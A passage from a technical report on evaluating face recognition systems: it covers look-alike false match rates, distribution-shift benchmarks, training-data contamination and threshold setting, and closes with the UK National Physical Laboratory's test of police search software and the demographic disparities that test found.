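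Estimating a false match rate for look-alikes takes many pairs, and the result depends heavily on how the tester chooses them. If the tester picks the pairs of strangers that the system under test scores as most similar, its false match rate on them will be high because they were selected for their high scores. Another vendor's algorithm is a better source of pairs, though it may share some of the tested system's weaknesses if both were trained on similar photographs. People can also choose pairs by eye, which tests whether the software makes the mistakes a human would, but they may miss pairs that only software confuses.

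Testers should fix the selection rule before seeing the system's scores, whichever method they use. The FMR on a set of look-alikes is useful for comparing two systems on the same pairs, at thresholds that give both the same FMR on ordinary pairs. An FMR of 20% on look-alikes doesn't mean that a fifth of strangers will match, and it can't be used in the FPIR formula.

### Why random pairs flatter a system

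Evaluators usually measure the false match rate (FMR) by comparing images of different people paired at random. Many of these pairs are easy to tell apart. A young woman of Korean descent and an elderly man of Polish descent will almost never match, but they count in the denominator just as two brothers would.

Suppose that half of random pairs share a sex, a fifth of those also share an ancestry, and a fifth of those are also of similar age. Then one random pair in 50 is alike in all three. If all the false matches come from such pairs, a system with an FMR of one in a million on random pairs has an FMR of one in 20,000 on these pairs.

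If a database has the same mix of people as the test, the matched-pair and random-pair rates give the same expected number of false matches. In a database of 100,000, about 2,000 people share a given suspect's sex, ancestry and age group. Multiplying these 2,000 by the matched-pair rate of 1 in 20,000 gives 0.1 expected false matches, as does multiplying all 100,000 by the random-pair rate of 1 in 1,000,000. Multiplying the matched-pair rate by the size of the whole database would overstate the number.

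The random-pair rate is misleading when the database has a different demographic mix. If everybody in the database shares the suspect's sex, ancestry and age group, the expected number of false matches is five, and FPIR rises from 9.5% to over 99%. Few databases are that uniform, but a police database often has a larger share of young men than the general population, and most of the people searched for may also be young men.

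Grother's slides show how large these differences can be in real data. In one chart, an algorithm from the vendor Innovatrics compares men aged 20 to 35 at a threshold meant to give an FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

| Two different men, born in | FMR |
|---|---|
| Poland and Ghana | About 1 in a million, the lowest value on the chart |
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
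| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

At the same threshold, two men from Ghana were about 15 times as likely to falsely match as two men from Poland. Country of birth is only a rough substitute for ancestry, and these figures describe one algorithm, but they still show that a single average false match rate would be wrong for most of these groups.

The differences also appear in database searches. In another chart, one algorithm's threshold was meant to give an FPIR of 0.2% (1 in 500). When the algorithm searched for East Asian women who weren't in the database, it returned another East Asian woman in 1 of every 16 searches. For Eastern European men, the corresponding rate was about 1 in 1,300.

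Matched pairs also better represent the errors that matter in an investigation. A search returns the most similar faces in the database, so the wrong candidates will mostly share the suspect's sex, approximate age and ancestry. A reviewer would quickly reject a candidate of the wrong sex or forty years too old, so the false matches most likely to survive review and lead to an arrest are those between people who are similar in all these respects.

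Testers still need random pairs to compare a system with published results, many of which use them. They should report the error rates for random and matched pairs side by side. They should also name each characteristic used for matching and state how closely the pairs had to agree, for example on age to within five years. The label "matched" isn't enough, since it could mean matching on sex alone, which removes only about half of the easy pairs.

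### Setting a threshold for a larger database

A threshold that works in a pilot project can fail when the agency connects a larger database. If the comparisons are independent and the mix of people stays the same, an FPIR measured with $N_1$ people can be converted to a database of $N_2$:

$$\text{FPIR}_2 = 1 - (1-\text{FPIR}_1)^{N_2/N_1}$$

The invented system from the start had an FPIR of 0.8% at a threshold of 0.60 with 100,000 people in the database. With the same software and threshold, the formula gives 7.7% for a million people and 55% for 10 million.

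Such a forecast can show that the old threshold is unsuitable, but it isn't accurate enough to set a new one, because the larger database may contain more relatives, duplicates or people of similar background. The tester should set the threshold from the results of non-mated searches against the full database. The probes for these searches must show people known not to be in the database, and those people should be similar in age, sex and ancestry to the people police search for. The tester should repeat the test as the database grows, because doubling the number of people in it roughly doubles a small FPIR.

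Testers should report the number of people in the database as well as the number of images. They should list results for twins, siblings and other look-alikes on separate lines, with the number of pairs and how they chose them. If a tester mixes 50 pairs of twins into a million random pairs, wrongly matching every pair of twins raises the false match rate (FMR) by only 0.005 percentage points.

A different algorithm or threshold may not help distinguish identical twins. Grother thinks people may be better than software at telling twins and siblings apart if the images are good enough. If the image is poor, an investigator can at least check whether the candidate has a sibling of about the same age before relying on the match.

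## Methods for testing vision models under distribution shift

After listing the conditions, a tester needs test images for each one and a fair way to score the results. Most of the general methods date from 2019 to 2021 and come from research on image classifiers, which sort single images into categories such as "dog" or "lorry". These methods need some changes for face recognition, because the people in the test must be absent from the training data, each error is made on a pair of images rather than a single image, and the scores of mated and non-mated pairs can shift separately.

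### Damaging clean images in steps

The easiest way to get difficult images is to damage clear ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) does this with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs of objects. Its test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The underlying photographs and labels stay the same, so any extra errors come from the damage.

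Some corruptions are harder than others, so the test divides each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network. For corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate at severity $s$. ResNet-50, a newer network, made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but its average corruption error was 76.7%, so on damaged images it made only about 23% fewer. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how far each network's error rate rose above its clean level, and by that measure the newer networks had gained almost nothing.

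Researchers are not supposed to train on the test's 15 corruptions. Earlier studies had found that training a network on one kind of blur doesn't prepare it for other kinds, so a network trained on all 15 might still fail on a sixteenth.

The 15 corruptions from 2019 are still in use. *GramLoop* (2026), which is about networks that detect and outline objects, uses them at five severities. It also uses 17 other perturbations modelled on real-world ones, and 6,782 images from six naturally different visual domains.

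In *OODFace*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to faces. They applied 20 corruptions and 10 changes of appearance, such as age, pose and makeup, each at five severities, to three existing benchmarks. The best known is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), with 6,000 pairs of web photographs. They tested 19 open networks and three commercial services. The table gives the share of LFW pairs that some of the networks judged correctly, where guessing would get half right.

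| Network | Clean images | Average of 20 corruptions | Salt-and-pepper noise | Average of 10 appearance changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.83% | 95.20% | 87.13% | 97.47% |
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 95.16% | 88.90% | 96.82% |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 92.49% | 70.70% | 97.16% |
| MobileFace | 99.43% | 91.50% | 76.15% | 96.74% |
| ShuffleNet | 99.43% | 88.84% | 59.54% | 96.66% |

Networks have become more accurate under some conditions. *DeepFace-EMD* (2021) reported that covering part of one face could cut accuracy on LFW from 99.38% to 81.12%. In the 2024 test, AdaFace still got 98.43% of pairs right when random patches covered 5% to 25% of the image, although those patches may have hidden less of the face.

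Kang and colleagues tested ten networks hardened against altered images and three programs that restore damaged ones. These remedies helped only a little, and restoration worsened results under some conditions. They also asked four general-purpose AI models to compare damaged faces, and GPT-4o-mini got 98.98% right. The percentages for all four models are consistent with a test of only 98 pairs, in which case GPT-4o-mini made one mistake.

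The results for appearance changes need caution too. AdaFace scored between 96.5% and 96.8% on every change of age, expression or pose, even when the program only opened the person's mouth. The same AI editing technique produced all eight of these changes. AdaFace scored over 99% on glasses and makeup, which other programs added. Most of the loss therefore probably comes from the editor slightly altering the person's identity, which weakens Kang and colleagues' conclusion that ageing does the most harm. A tester can check whether the editor alters identity by running images through it with the change set to zero.

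Five levels of severity can also be too coarse. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) tested mugshots shrunk until the eyes were about six pixels apart, and then about five. At a fixed threshold, the share of people in the database whom the system accepted fell from 33% to 0.9%. The levels should therefore cover the range of real probes in the search log, with small steps wherever the results change quickly.

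### New photographs, and people the network has not seen

Artificial damage can show which defect causes misses, but real probe images combine several defects. Even new images collected in the same way as the old ones can be harder to classify. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled *WILDS*, ten datasets whose shifts arise in real use. In one of them, a network trained to recognise tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from another hospital.

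NIST's kiosk and webcam photographs are the nearest equivalent for faces. But testing on new photographs understates the error rate if the network was trained on other photographs of the same people, because it then recognises them better than it would a typical suspect.

Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured how much better this makes a system look than it is. They first looked for people in one dataset, MS1MV3, who also appear in WebFace42M, the training set of 2 million people. A simple similarity cut-off might have flagged look-alikes as the same person, because almost anyone has a fairly close double among 2 million faces. To measure how close such doubles are, they searched the training set for 4,000 of the people in it, with each person's own entry hidden. Only 0.1% of the best remaining matches scored above 0.52, so they used that score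 as the cut-off. They ran the search with a network trained on a different dataset, because one trained on WebFace42M would have been unusually good at recognising the people in it.

The search flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3. Dai and colleagues removed them, along with duplicates, and recalculated the miss rates of a network trained on WebFace42M, without changing the network.

| FMR at the threshold | FNMR, everyone | FNMR, after removal | Increase |
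|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% | 3.6 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% | 6.3 times |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.38% | 19.14% | 13.9 times |

The misses in the last row increase for two reasons. Pairs of photographs of the same person score lower among the remaining people, which alone would multiply the misses by 3.4 at the old threshold. The threshold also has to rise from 0.34 to 0.53, because the most similar strangers score much higher when the network hasn't trained on them. This rise multiplies the misses by another 4.1.

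The experiment may overstate the effect, because it kept only people who didn't match anybody in WebFace42M, and people with bad photographs or wrong labels would be more likely to go unmatched. To find out how much harder the remaining people are to recognize, somebody would have to test them with a network that had trained on neither them nor the people who were removed. The smaller test set doesn't explain the effect, since removing the same number of people at random left the miss rate almost unchanged.

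How researchers found the people in a test set is a good clue to whether those people also appear in the training data. Dai and colleagues also checked five benchmarks of masked faces for this overlap. They flagged 60% and 49% of the people in two sets scraped from the web using lists of celebrities, but at most 0.3% in three sets for which researchers had photographed people themselves. Vendors rarely publish their training data, so a tester of a commercial system should use volunteers or photographs that have never been online.

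### Keeping the threshold fixed

In an invented system, the scores of non-mated pairs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and those of mated pairs a bell curve with a mean of 0.7 and the same deviation. The threshold is 0.475. If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, the error rates are

$$\text{FMR} = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.475-0}{0.1}\right) = 1-\Phi(4.75) \approx 0.000001$$

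$$\text{FNMR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.475-0.7}{0.1}\right) = \Phi(-2.25) \approx 1.2\%$$

Now suppose that a different kind of image moves the non-mated mean up to 0.1 and the mated mean down to 0.5.

| Images and threshold | FMR | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.475 | 1 in a million | 1.2% |
| Shifted, 0.475 | 88 in a million | 40% |
| Shifted, raised to 0.575 | 1 in a million | 77% |

At the old threshold, the false match rate (FMR) rises nearly ninetyfold and the false non-match rate (FNMR) reaches 40%. If comparisons are independent, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) in a database of 10,000 people would rise from 1% to 59%.

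A tester who chose a new threshold for the shifted images could miss most of the increase in errors at the old one. With equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, the most accurate threshold lies halfway between their mean scores. Setting it separately for each set of images gives 99.98% accuracy on the ordinary images and 97.7% on the shifted ones. If the shift had instead raised both means by 0.1, accuracy at the best threshold wouldn't have changed, but false matches at the old threshold would still have risen nearly ninetyfold.

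Evaluators must set the threshold on ordinary images and then test it unchanged on shifted ones. A second result, with the threshold readjusted for the shifted images, is also useful because it shows whether a separate threshold for that kind of image would help.

Face benchmarks often readjust the decision threshold. *Data-specific Adaptive Threshold for Face Recognition and Authentication* (2018) describes the standard LFW procedure, which divides the pairs into ten parts and chooses a threshold for each split. For the commercial services, Kang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each dataset. Accuracy figures from such tests may understate the errors that the same images would cause at a threshold an agency had already set.

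Real scores also don't follow bell curves. In the data from Dai and colleagues, the non-mated scores of people who were in the training set and people who weren't have almost identical distributions up to the 99.9th percentile. A bell curve fitted to the scores in that range would put the one-in-a-million threshold at about 0.23 for both groups. The measured thresholds were 0.31 for people in the training set and 0.53 for the others. A tester therefore has to measure the highest non-mated scores directly.

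#### Thresholds carried over to other images

Pangelinan and colleagues set a threshold of 0.495 on clear mugshots and used the same threshold on damaged copies. Their databases included up to 12,926 Black men. The table gives results for the full set, with two reference images per person. The last two columns show the results if the researchers had known the condition in advance and picked the threshold at which the two error rates were equal.

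| Probe | People in the database accepted at 0.495 | Others wrongly accepted at 0.495 | Equal-error threshold | People in the database accepted | Others wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.495 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| About 6 pixels between the eyes | 33.0% | 0% | 0.373 | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| About 5 pixels between the eyes | 0.9% | 0% | 0.322 | 64.4% | 34.9% |

At the fixed threshold, misses rose and false positives disappeared, much as false positives fell with heavy damage in the experiment by Cuellar and colleagues. The invented example describes a different shift, which makes strangers look more alike, and a test of low resolution alone wouldn't reveal it. Lowering the threshold recovered many of the missed people, but for the smallest faces it also produced a false positive in about a third of searches for people not in the database.

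A threshold can also be too strict from the start. The EU's rules for its new border system require the central matching service to have an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%, but they don't tell member states how to set their own thresholds. Real photographs for setting thresholds are hard to obtain legally, so Apila (2026) tried artificial faces in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*.

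Two sets of artificial faces gave very different thresholds, 0.492 and 0.640, for the same target false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. On real portraits, the lower threshold produced an FMR of 0.0007%, about 140 times lower than the target. It still missed very few same-person pairs, so the error in FMR did little harm there. At the strictest target, an FMR of 0.001%, the thresholds from the two sets missed 0.2% and 5.9% of same-person pairs. Apila reports that every threshold did significantly worse on less controlled photographs.

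The generated faces of different people were too similar to each other. Their average similarity score was 0.107 in one set and 0.199 in the other, compared with 0.015 for real faces of different people. This adds to the suspicion that the face generator caused some of the false positives that Cuellar and colleagues found in undamaged images.

### The worst group and the worst condition

An average can hide a system's failure on one group, so researchers began to report the worst group's result as well. *WILDS*, for example, also reports accuracy on satellite images for the worst-performing region of the world.

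Error rates for different groups have to be compared at the same threshold, or the comparison can hide a difference between the groups. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) reports that, when men and women were compared at equal false match rates (FMRs), their accuracy curves looked nearly the same on three sets of controlled photographs. Equal FMRs required a different threshold for each sex. The threshold that gave men an FMR of 1 in 100,000 gave women an FMR of about 1 in 10,000, so a system that used it for everyone would have falsely matched women about ten times as often.

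Reporting error rates separately for each group also makes results easier to apply in a new place. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark for fairness across visual domains, distinguishes a change in the mix of groups from a change in how images relate to their labels. If only the mix changes, a tester can recalculate the average error rate from the old group rates, but a change in how the images look requires a new test.

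An average over several image conditions can also hide a poor result on one of them. Kang and colleagues group defocus blur, colour shift and pixelation as "sensor" corruptions and call their effect negligible for most networks. AdaFace averaged about 96% on the three. It scored 99.8% on colour shift and on pixelation but 87.3% on defocus blur, its third-worst result among all 20 corruptions. A police force with badly focused cameras would learn more from the defocus result than from the category average.

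Each test condition covers both the probe and the reference image, so four kinds of probe and three kinds of reference image make 12 combinations. The worst combination may involve a kind of reference image that seems unlikely to cause errors by itself. A false match also involves two people, so the tester has to say whether a group's false match rate (FMR) was measured on pairs within the group or on pairs of its members with people outside it.

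The worst of many results is partly due to chance. If ten groups all have a true miss rate of 10% and the tester has 100 independent mated pairs for each, the worst group will show a miss rate of about 15% on average. The tester should name the important groups in advance and check any surprising result on new images.

### Predicting shifted accuracy from clean accuracy

If accuracy on clean images predicted accuracy on difficult ones, much of this testing would be unnecessary. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that for many classifiers and natural shifts it nearly does. On a suitable scale, the results for different networks fall close to a straight line:

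$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

A tester could estimate $a$ and $b$ from networks already tested on both kinds of image and use them to predict how a new network would do. The relation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for the tissue slides in *WILDS*.

Face recognition seems to follow a similar pattern. Across the 19 networks in Kang and colleagues, the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy after appearance changes is 0.98, calculated from the paper's tables. For corruptions it is 0.77, or about 0.6 without the two networks that did worst on clean images. The paper goes too far in describing corruption robustness as uncorrelated with clean accuracy. Clean accuracy can help rule out weak systems, but it is a poor guide to choosing among strong ones. For example, TopoFR made fewer than half as many errors as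 ArcFace on clean pairs but about 55% more on corrupted ones.

Some differences in accuracy on clean images are also too small to trust. On 6,000 pairs, accuracies of 99.78% and 99.83% differ by three pairs. Overlap between the training and test data distorts the comparison further. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a public network at first seemed to miss 3.2 times as many people as their own network at a false match rate of one in a million. After they removed the people who appeared in both the training and test data, the ratio fell to 1.5.

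A more basic limitation for face matching is that predicted accuracy doesn't give the split between misses and false matches at a fixed threshold. In the invented example, the two error rates changed by very different factors. A buyer can use clean accuracy to draw up a shortlist, but still has to test the shortlisted systems.

### Declining to answer

Some systems try to detect unfamiliar images and reject them. A classifier can do this crudely by rejecting any image for which its confidence in the top category is low. An ordinary face embedding has no confidence score, so researchers have had to add one, for example with quality gates.

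*Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) replaces the single embedding of a face with a distribution that gives a best estimate of each feature and its uncertainty. A blurred face should get a wide distribution, so the system can reject the image or refer it to a person. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) finds that the embeddings of unrecognisable faces tend to cluster together, whoever the faces belong to, and scores an image by how far its embedding lies from that cluster. A face detector's confidence doesn't measure recognisability, since it can be high for a blurred face that nobody could identify.

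Dai and colleagues found a similar cluster when they searched WebFace42M for people from IJB-C, another benchmark. Over a third of the matches they flagged were to training images with no discernible face, such as blank crops, although only about 3% of the training images were like that. Thirty images accounted for 184 of the 510 matches. This is evidence from real data that bad images can falsely match many different people.

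#### Scoring the refusals

One common score is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random ordinary one. Another is the share of unfamiliar images it catches when it is set to wrongly refuse a fixed share of ordinary ones, such as 5%. Neither score accounts for how common unfamiliar images are, which affects what users experience. If 2% of searches use unfamiliar images, and the detector catches 80% of those while wrongly refusing 5% of ordinary ones, about three quarters of the images it refuses will be ordinary.

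As with a quality gate, the results must also include the refused images. Kang and colleagues found that the three commercial services refused very different shares of the images when tested on LFW pairs with Gaussian noise.

| Service | Refused | Correct among those accepted | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 90.0% | 99.2% | 10.0% |
| iFLYTEK | 71.8% | 91.7% | 25.9% |
| Tencent | 48.9% | 95.9% | 49.1% |

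Aliyun was the most accurate when it answered, but it seldom answered. The last column counts every refusal as an error, which is too harsh because refusing to compare two different people can't cause a false match. If half of the refused pairs showed different people, and those refusals counted as correct, Aliyun's 10% would become 55%. Reporting mated and non-mated pairs separately avoids this problem.

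The rejection threshold can also fail on new images. *Doctor Trigger* (2026), a paper on a face verification framework, fitted a rejection threshold to the genuine faces in one dataset and reused it on other datasets. In some cases it rejected none of their genuine faces, and in others it rejected up to about 125 times the intended share. A detector meant to protect against distribution shift therefore needs the same fixed-threshold test as the matcher.

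#### A sharp photograph of the wrong person

All of these detectors examine the probe. A clear portrait of someone who isn't in the database passes them because it resembles the training images, has low uncertainty and lies far from the unrecognisable cluster. A publicity photograph of a celebrity used as a stand-in passes for the same reasons. Cuellar and colleagues note that investigators are least likely to question a match when the picture looks ideal.

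A system therefore needs a separate way to judge whether the person is in the database. Most use a threshold on the top score. Some methods refine this by modelling the highest scores that people outside the database get, then estimating how likely the top score is to be one of those. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) instead uses the ranks of the top candidate's other photographs, which should also be near the top if the candidate is the right person. This requires more than one reference image per person, and if the top candidate is the person's identical twin, the twin's other photographs would probably rank high too.

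Pangelinan and colleagues tested a system that accepts a match only if ten networks all rank the same person first. In searches for people who were in the database, using images with about five pixels between the eyes, the ten networks agreed only about a third of the time, but when they did, they were right in at least 97% of cases. With a single network and the equal-error threshold for that condition, the accepted person was the right one in only 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the database.

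The vote was weakest on clear photographs. When the person wasn't in the database, all ten networks returned the same wrong person in 6.1% of searches with clear photographs, compared with 1.6% for the smallest faces. The simple threshold of 0.495 wrongly accepted a match in only 0.2% of the clear searches. If nine in ten searches are for people who aren't in the database, about 35% of the unanimous answers from clear photographs would be wrong. The ten networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values, so a more varied group might return the same wrong person less often. But a much larger database would contain closer look-alikes, which could make unanimous errors more common.

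Anyone testing a refusal method should include clear photographs of people known not to be in the database, and report how many of the resulting false positives the method stops.

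## Designing the test and computing the error rates

After choosing the conditions and collecting images for them, a tester has to decide what kind of test to run, how many people to include and what to count as an error. Testers who make different choices can publish quite different error rates for the same software.

### Three kinds of evaluation

ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, distinguishes three kinds of evaluation.

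| Evaluation | What the tester does | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Runs the software on stored images or video | How algorithms compare on identical images, at any threshold | The effect of cameras, staff and surroundings in a particular place |
| Scenario | Has volunteers use a complete system in a mock-up of the intended setting | How the camera, the software and people's behaviour work together | Whether the mock-up resembles real use |
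| Operational | Measures a system while it is in real use | Results for the actual people, cameras and staff | The miss rate, because nobody knows who should have been recognised |

Retrospective search uses stored images as probes, so a technology evaluation can come close to real use if the tester chooses probes of the same kinds as those in the search log.

### The test of the UK's national police database

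British forces search the custody photographs in the Police National Database with software from Cognitec. The database has about 19 million searchable images and is searched about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, ran a technology evaluation of the software for the Home Office and reported it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL tested version 5.5 because the police use it, and a test of a newer version would not have described the searches they were running. The current version is 5.9, and Cognitec says its upgrades have improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

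The images came from 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2023) had used the same people for an earlier study of NEC's software. The 3,914 photographs of them included custody-style portraits, pictures taken by somebody else with a phone or camera, and selfies. NPL put one portrait of each volunteer into a reference database with about 180,000 real custody images of about 116,000 other people. It used the remaining 3,513 photographs as probes for the mated searches. For the non-mated searches, it used all 3,914 and left the volunteer's own portrait out of the database.

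Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches, or 99.91%. Of the other three, it ranked the right person second in two and could not extract a face in the third. With a threshold, the results were as follows.

| Threshold | Non-mated searches that return a stranger (FPIR) | Mated searches that return the right person (TPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
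| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

NPL's table gives some idea of the undisclosed threshold behind the Home Office's 99% hit rate for police searches. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) reaches 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 2.7% of searches for people who weren't in the database returned someone else, even though the test database was about a hundredth the size of the real one.

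#### What the probes left out

All the probes were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, nearly six times as many as an ArcFace-type network keeps after alignment. If a phone picture was blurred or the volunteer's eyes were closed, the photographer set it aside and took another. Volunteers could wear sunglasses and hats, and the lighting varied except in the custody-style portraits. But the test included no images from ceiling cameras, distant faces, photographs of screens, or pairs of photographs taken many years apart.

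The Home Office says real probes typically come from security cameras, phone footage, dashcams, doorbells and social media. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that inspectors found officers uploading blurred photographs and frames with several faces. The 99.91% therefore does not measure how often the software finds someone from a poor camera still. NPL warns that scores change with image quality and that users may have to adjust the threshold.

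### How much a result of zero proves

At a threshold of 0.90, NPL saw no false positives in 3,914 searches. The true rate could still be above zero, since a rare error may simply not have happened during the test. If the true FPIR is $p$ and the searches are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ searches is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

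$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,914 searches, the upper bound is 0.08%. But the searches weren't independent, because each volunteer supplied about ten photographs. If a volunteer closely resembles someone in the database, several of their photographs will probably match that person. In the worst case, where all of a volunteer's photographs succeed or fail together, the test had only 401 independent units and the upper bound is 0.74%.

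NPL's figures for a threshold of 0.80 show roughly where the truth lies. There, FPIR was 2.7% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a range of about two standard errors either side gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.) Had the 3,914 searches been independent, the standard error would have been

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.027 \times 0.973}{3914}} \approx 0.26 \text{ percentage points}$$

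The real one was about twice as large. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the searches were worth only about 1,050 independent ones. The usual formula for this loss is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $k$ is the number of people, $m$ the number of images of each, and $\rho$ how strongly the results for one person's images go together, from 0 to 1. NPL's figures imply a $\rho$ of about 0.3. At that value, even thousands of photographs of each volunteer would be worth no more than about 1,300 independent searches. To learn more about false positives, a tester needs more people.

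The table gives the upper bound for each way of counting. The last column gives the corresponding bound for a database of 19 million images, calculated with the formula used earlier for larger databases.

| Independent units | Number | Upper bound on FPIR, 180,000 images | Upper bound on FPIR, 19 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3,914 | 0.08% | 8% |
| Rough estimate from the standard error | 1,050 | 0.28% | 26% |
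| People | 401 | 0.74% | 55% |

These are limits on what the test can rule out, and the true rates may be far lower. The last column also depends on the assumptions that comparisons are independent, that the larger database has the same mix of people and share of repeated images as the test's, and that police search only clear photographs. None of these is likely to hold exactly. Still, if a test produces no false positives, a sizeable share of non-mated searches in the real database could nevertheless return a stranger.

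#### How many people to recruit

A tester can use the same formulas before the test. To show with 95% confidence that FPIR is below 0.1%, about 3,000 people are needed, and none of them may produce a false positive. To measure a rate $p$ to within $d$ either way, the number of people needed, with one search each, is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

To estimate a miss rate near 10% with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, the tester needs about 860 people in every condition that gets a separate rate. Comparing two groups requires about 430 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting that one has a miss rate of 10% and the other 5%. Using several photographs of each person reduces these numbers somewhat. NPL's test had between 45 and 86 people in each combination of ethnicity and gender, so it could detect only large differences.

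### Differences between groups

NPL found large differences. The table gives false positives at a threshold of 0.80 and hit rates at 0.90, with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | People | FPIR at 0.80 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% (0.9) | 96.9% (1.0) |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% (2.2) | 99.0% (0.5) |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% (2.6) | 90.1% (2.1) |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% (0.3) | 83.0% (2.9) |
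| White women | 82 | 0.1% (0.1) | 92.1% (1.3) |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% (0.0) | 90.5% (1.5) |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for white people of both sexes together. The rate for Black women has a 95% interval of about 5% to 15%, so chance can't explain the gap.

The size of the gap is much less certain. Wilding and Boffey write in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the software produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women (9.9% versus 0.1%). But the standard error for white people equals the rate itself, as happens when a single person accounts for all of a group's false positives. The figures are consistent with one false positive from one white woman. A second, from another white woman, would have cut the ratio to about 50.

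Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives for every group, but the software then missed 17% of mated searches for Black men and 1% of those for Asian men. A threshold that gives all groups the same FPIR can still give them different miss rates.

In a retrospective search, a false positive puts a stranger in the database at risk. NPL therefore also counted the top candidates from each demographic group in non-mated searches, weighting the probes to match the people police arrest. White men made up 69% of those arrests but 29% of the top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7% of the arrests and 27% of the candidates, and Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the candidates. Part of this imbalance comes from the test database, which held equal numbers of all six groups. The real database presumably has far more white men, so a search has more white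 men to return.

The same weighting shows that a forecast for the full database depends heavily on how it is calculated. Converting the overall FPIR of 2.7% at 0.80 to a database of 19 million images gives 94%. Converting each group's rate separately and then weighting by arrests gives about 13%, if the zero rate for white men is exact. Neither figure accounts for the different make-up of the real database.

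### The threshold that police forces had reversed

Wilding and Boffey report, from police documents, that NPL's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024. (The Information Commissioner's Office complains in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody told it until over a year later.) The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the differences between groups were much smaller, but the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, summarising a report by the police inspectorate, dates both the announcement and the reversal to November 2024.

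The forces' reason was that they were getting fewer leads. According to the documents, the change significantly reduced bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". Pete Fussey, a professor who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, objected that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. In response to the bias, the Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigator check every potential match.

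The forces' complaint has some merit. Real stills score lower than NPL's portraits, so a threshold that lowers TPIR by 7 points on portraits could lower it far more on doorbell footage, and a missed match can leave a serious crime unsolved. But the fall from 56% to 14% in searches returning a potential match doesn't measure how many correct matches were lost, because it also counts searches that returned only strangers. At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter setting would have removed about 10,500 candidate lists, and the published figures don't show how many of them contained the right person.

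The council could have counted the correct matches lost at the higher threshold by taking a sample of solved cases in which other evidence had confirmed the suspect's identity, and searching the original probe images again at both thresholds. The sample should include suspects whom police identified without face recognition. Otherwise it would contain only people already found at the lower threshold.

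### The replacement algorithm

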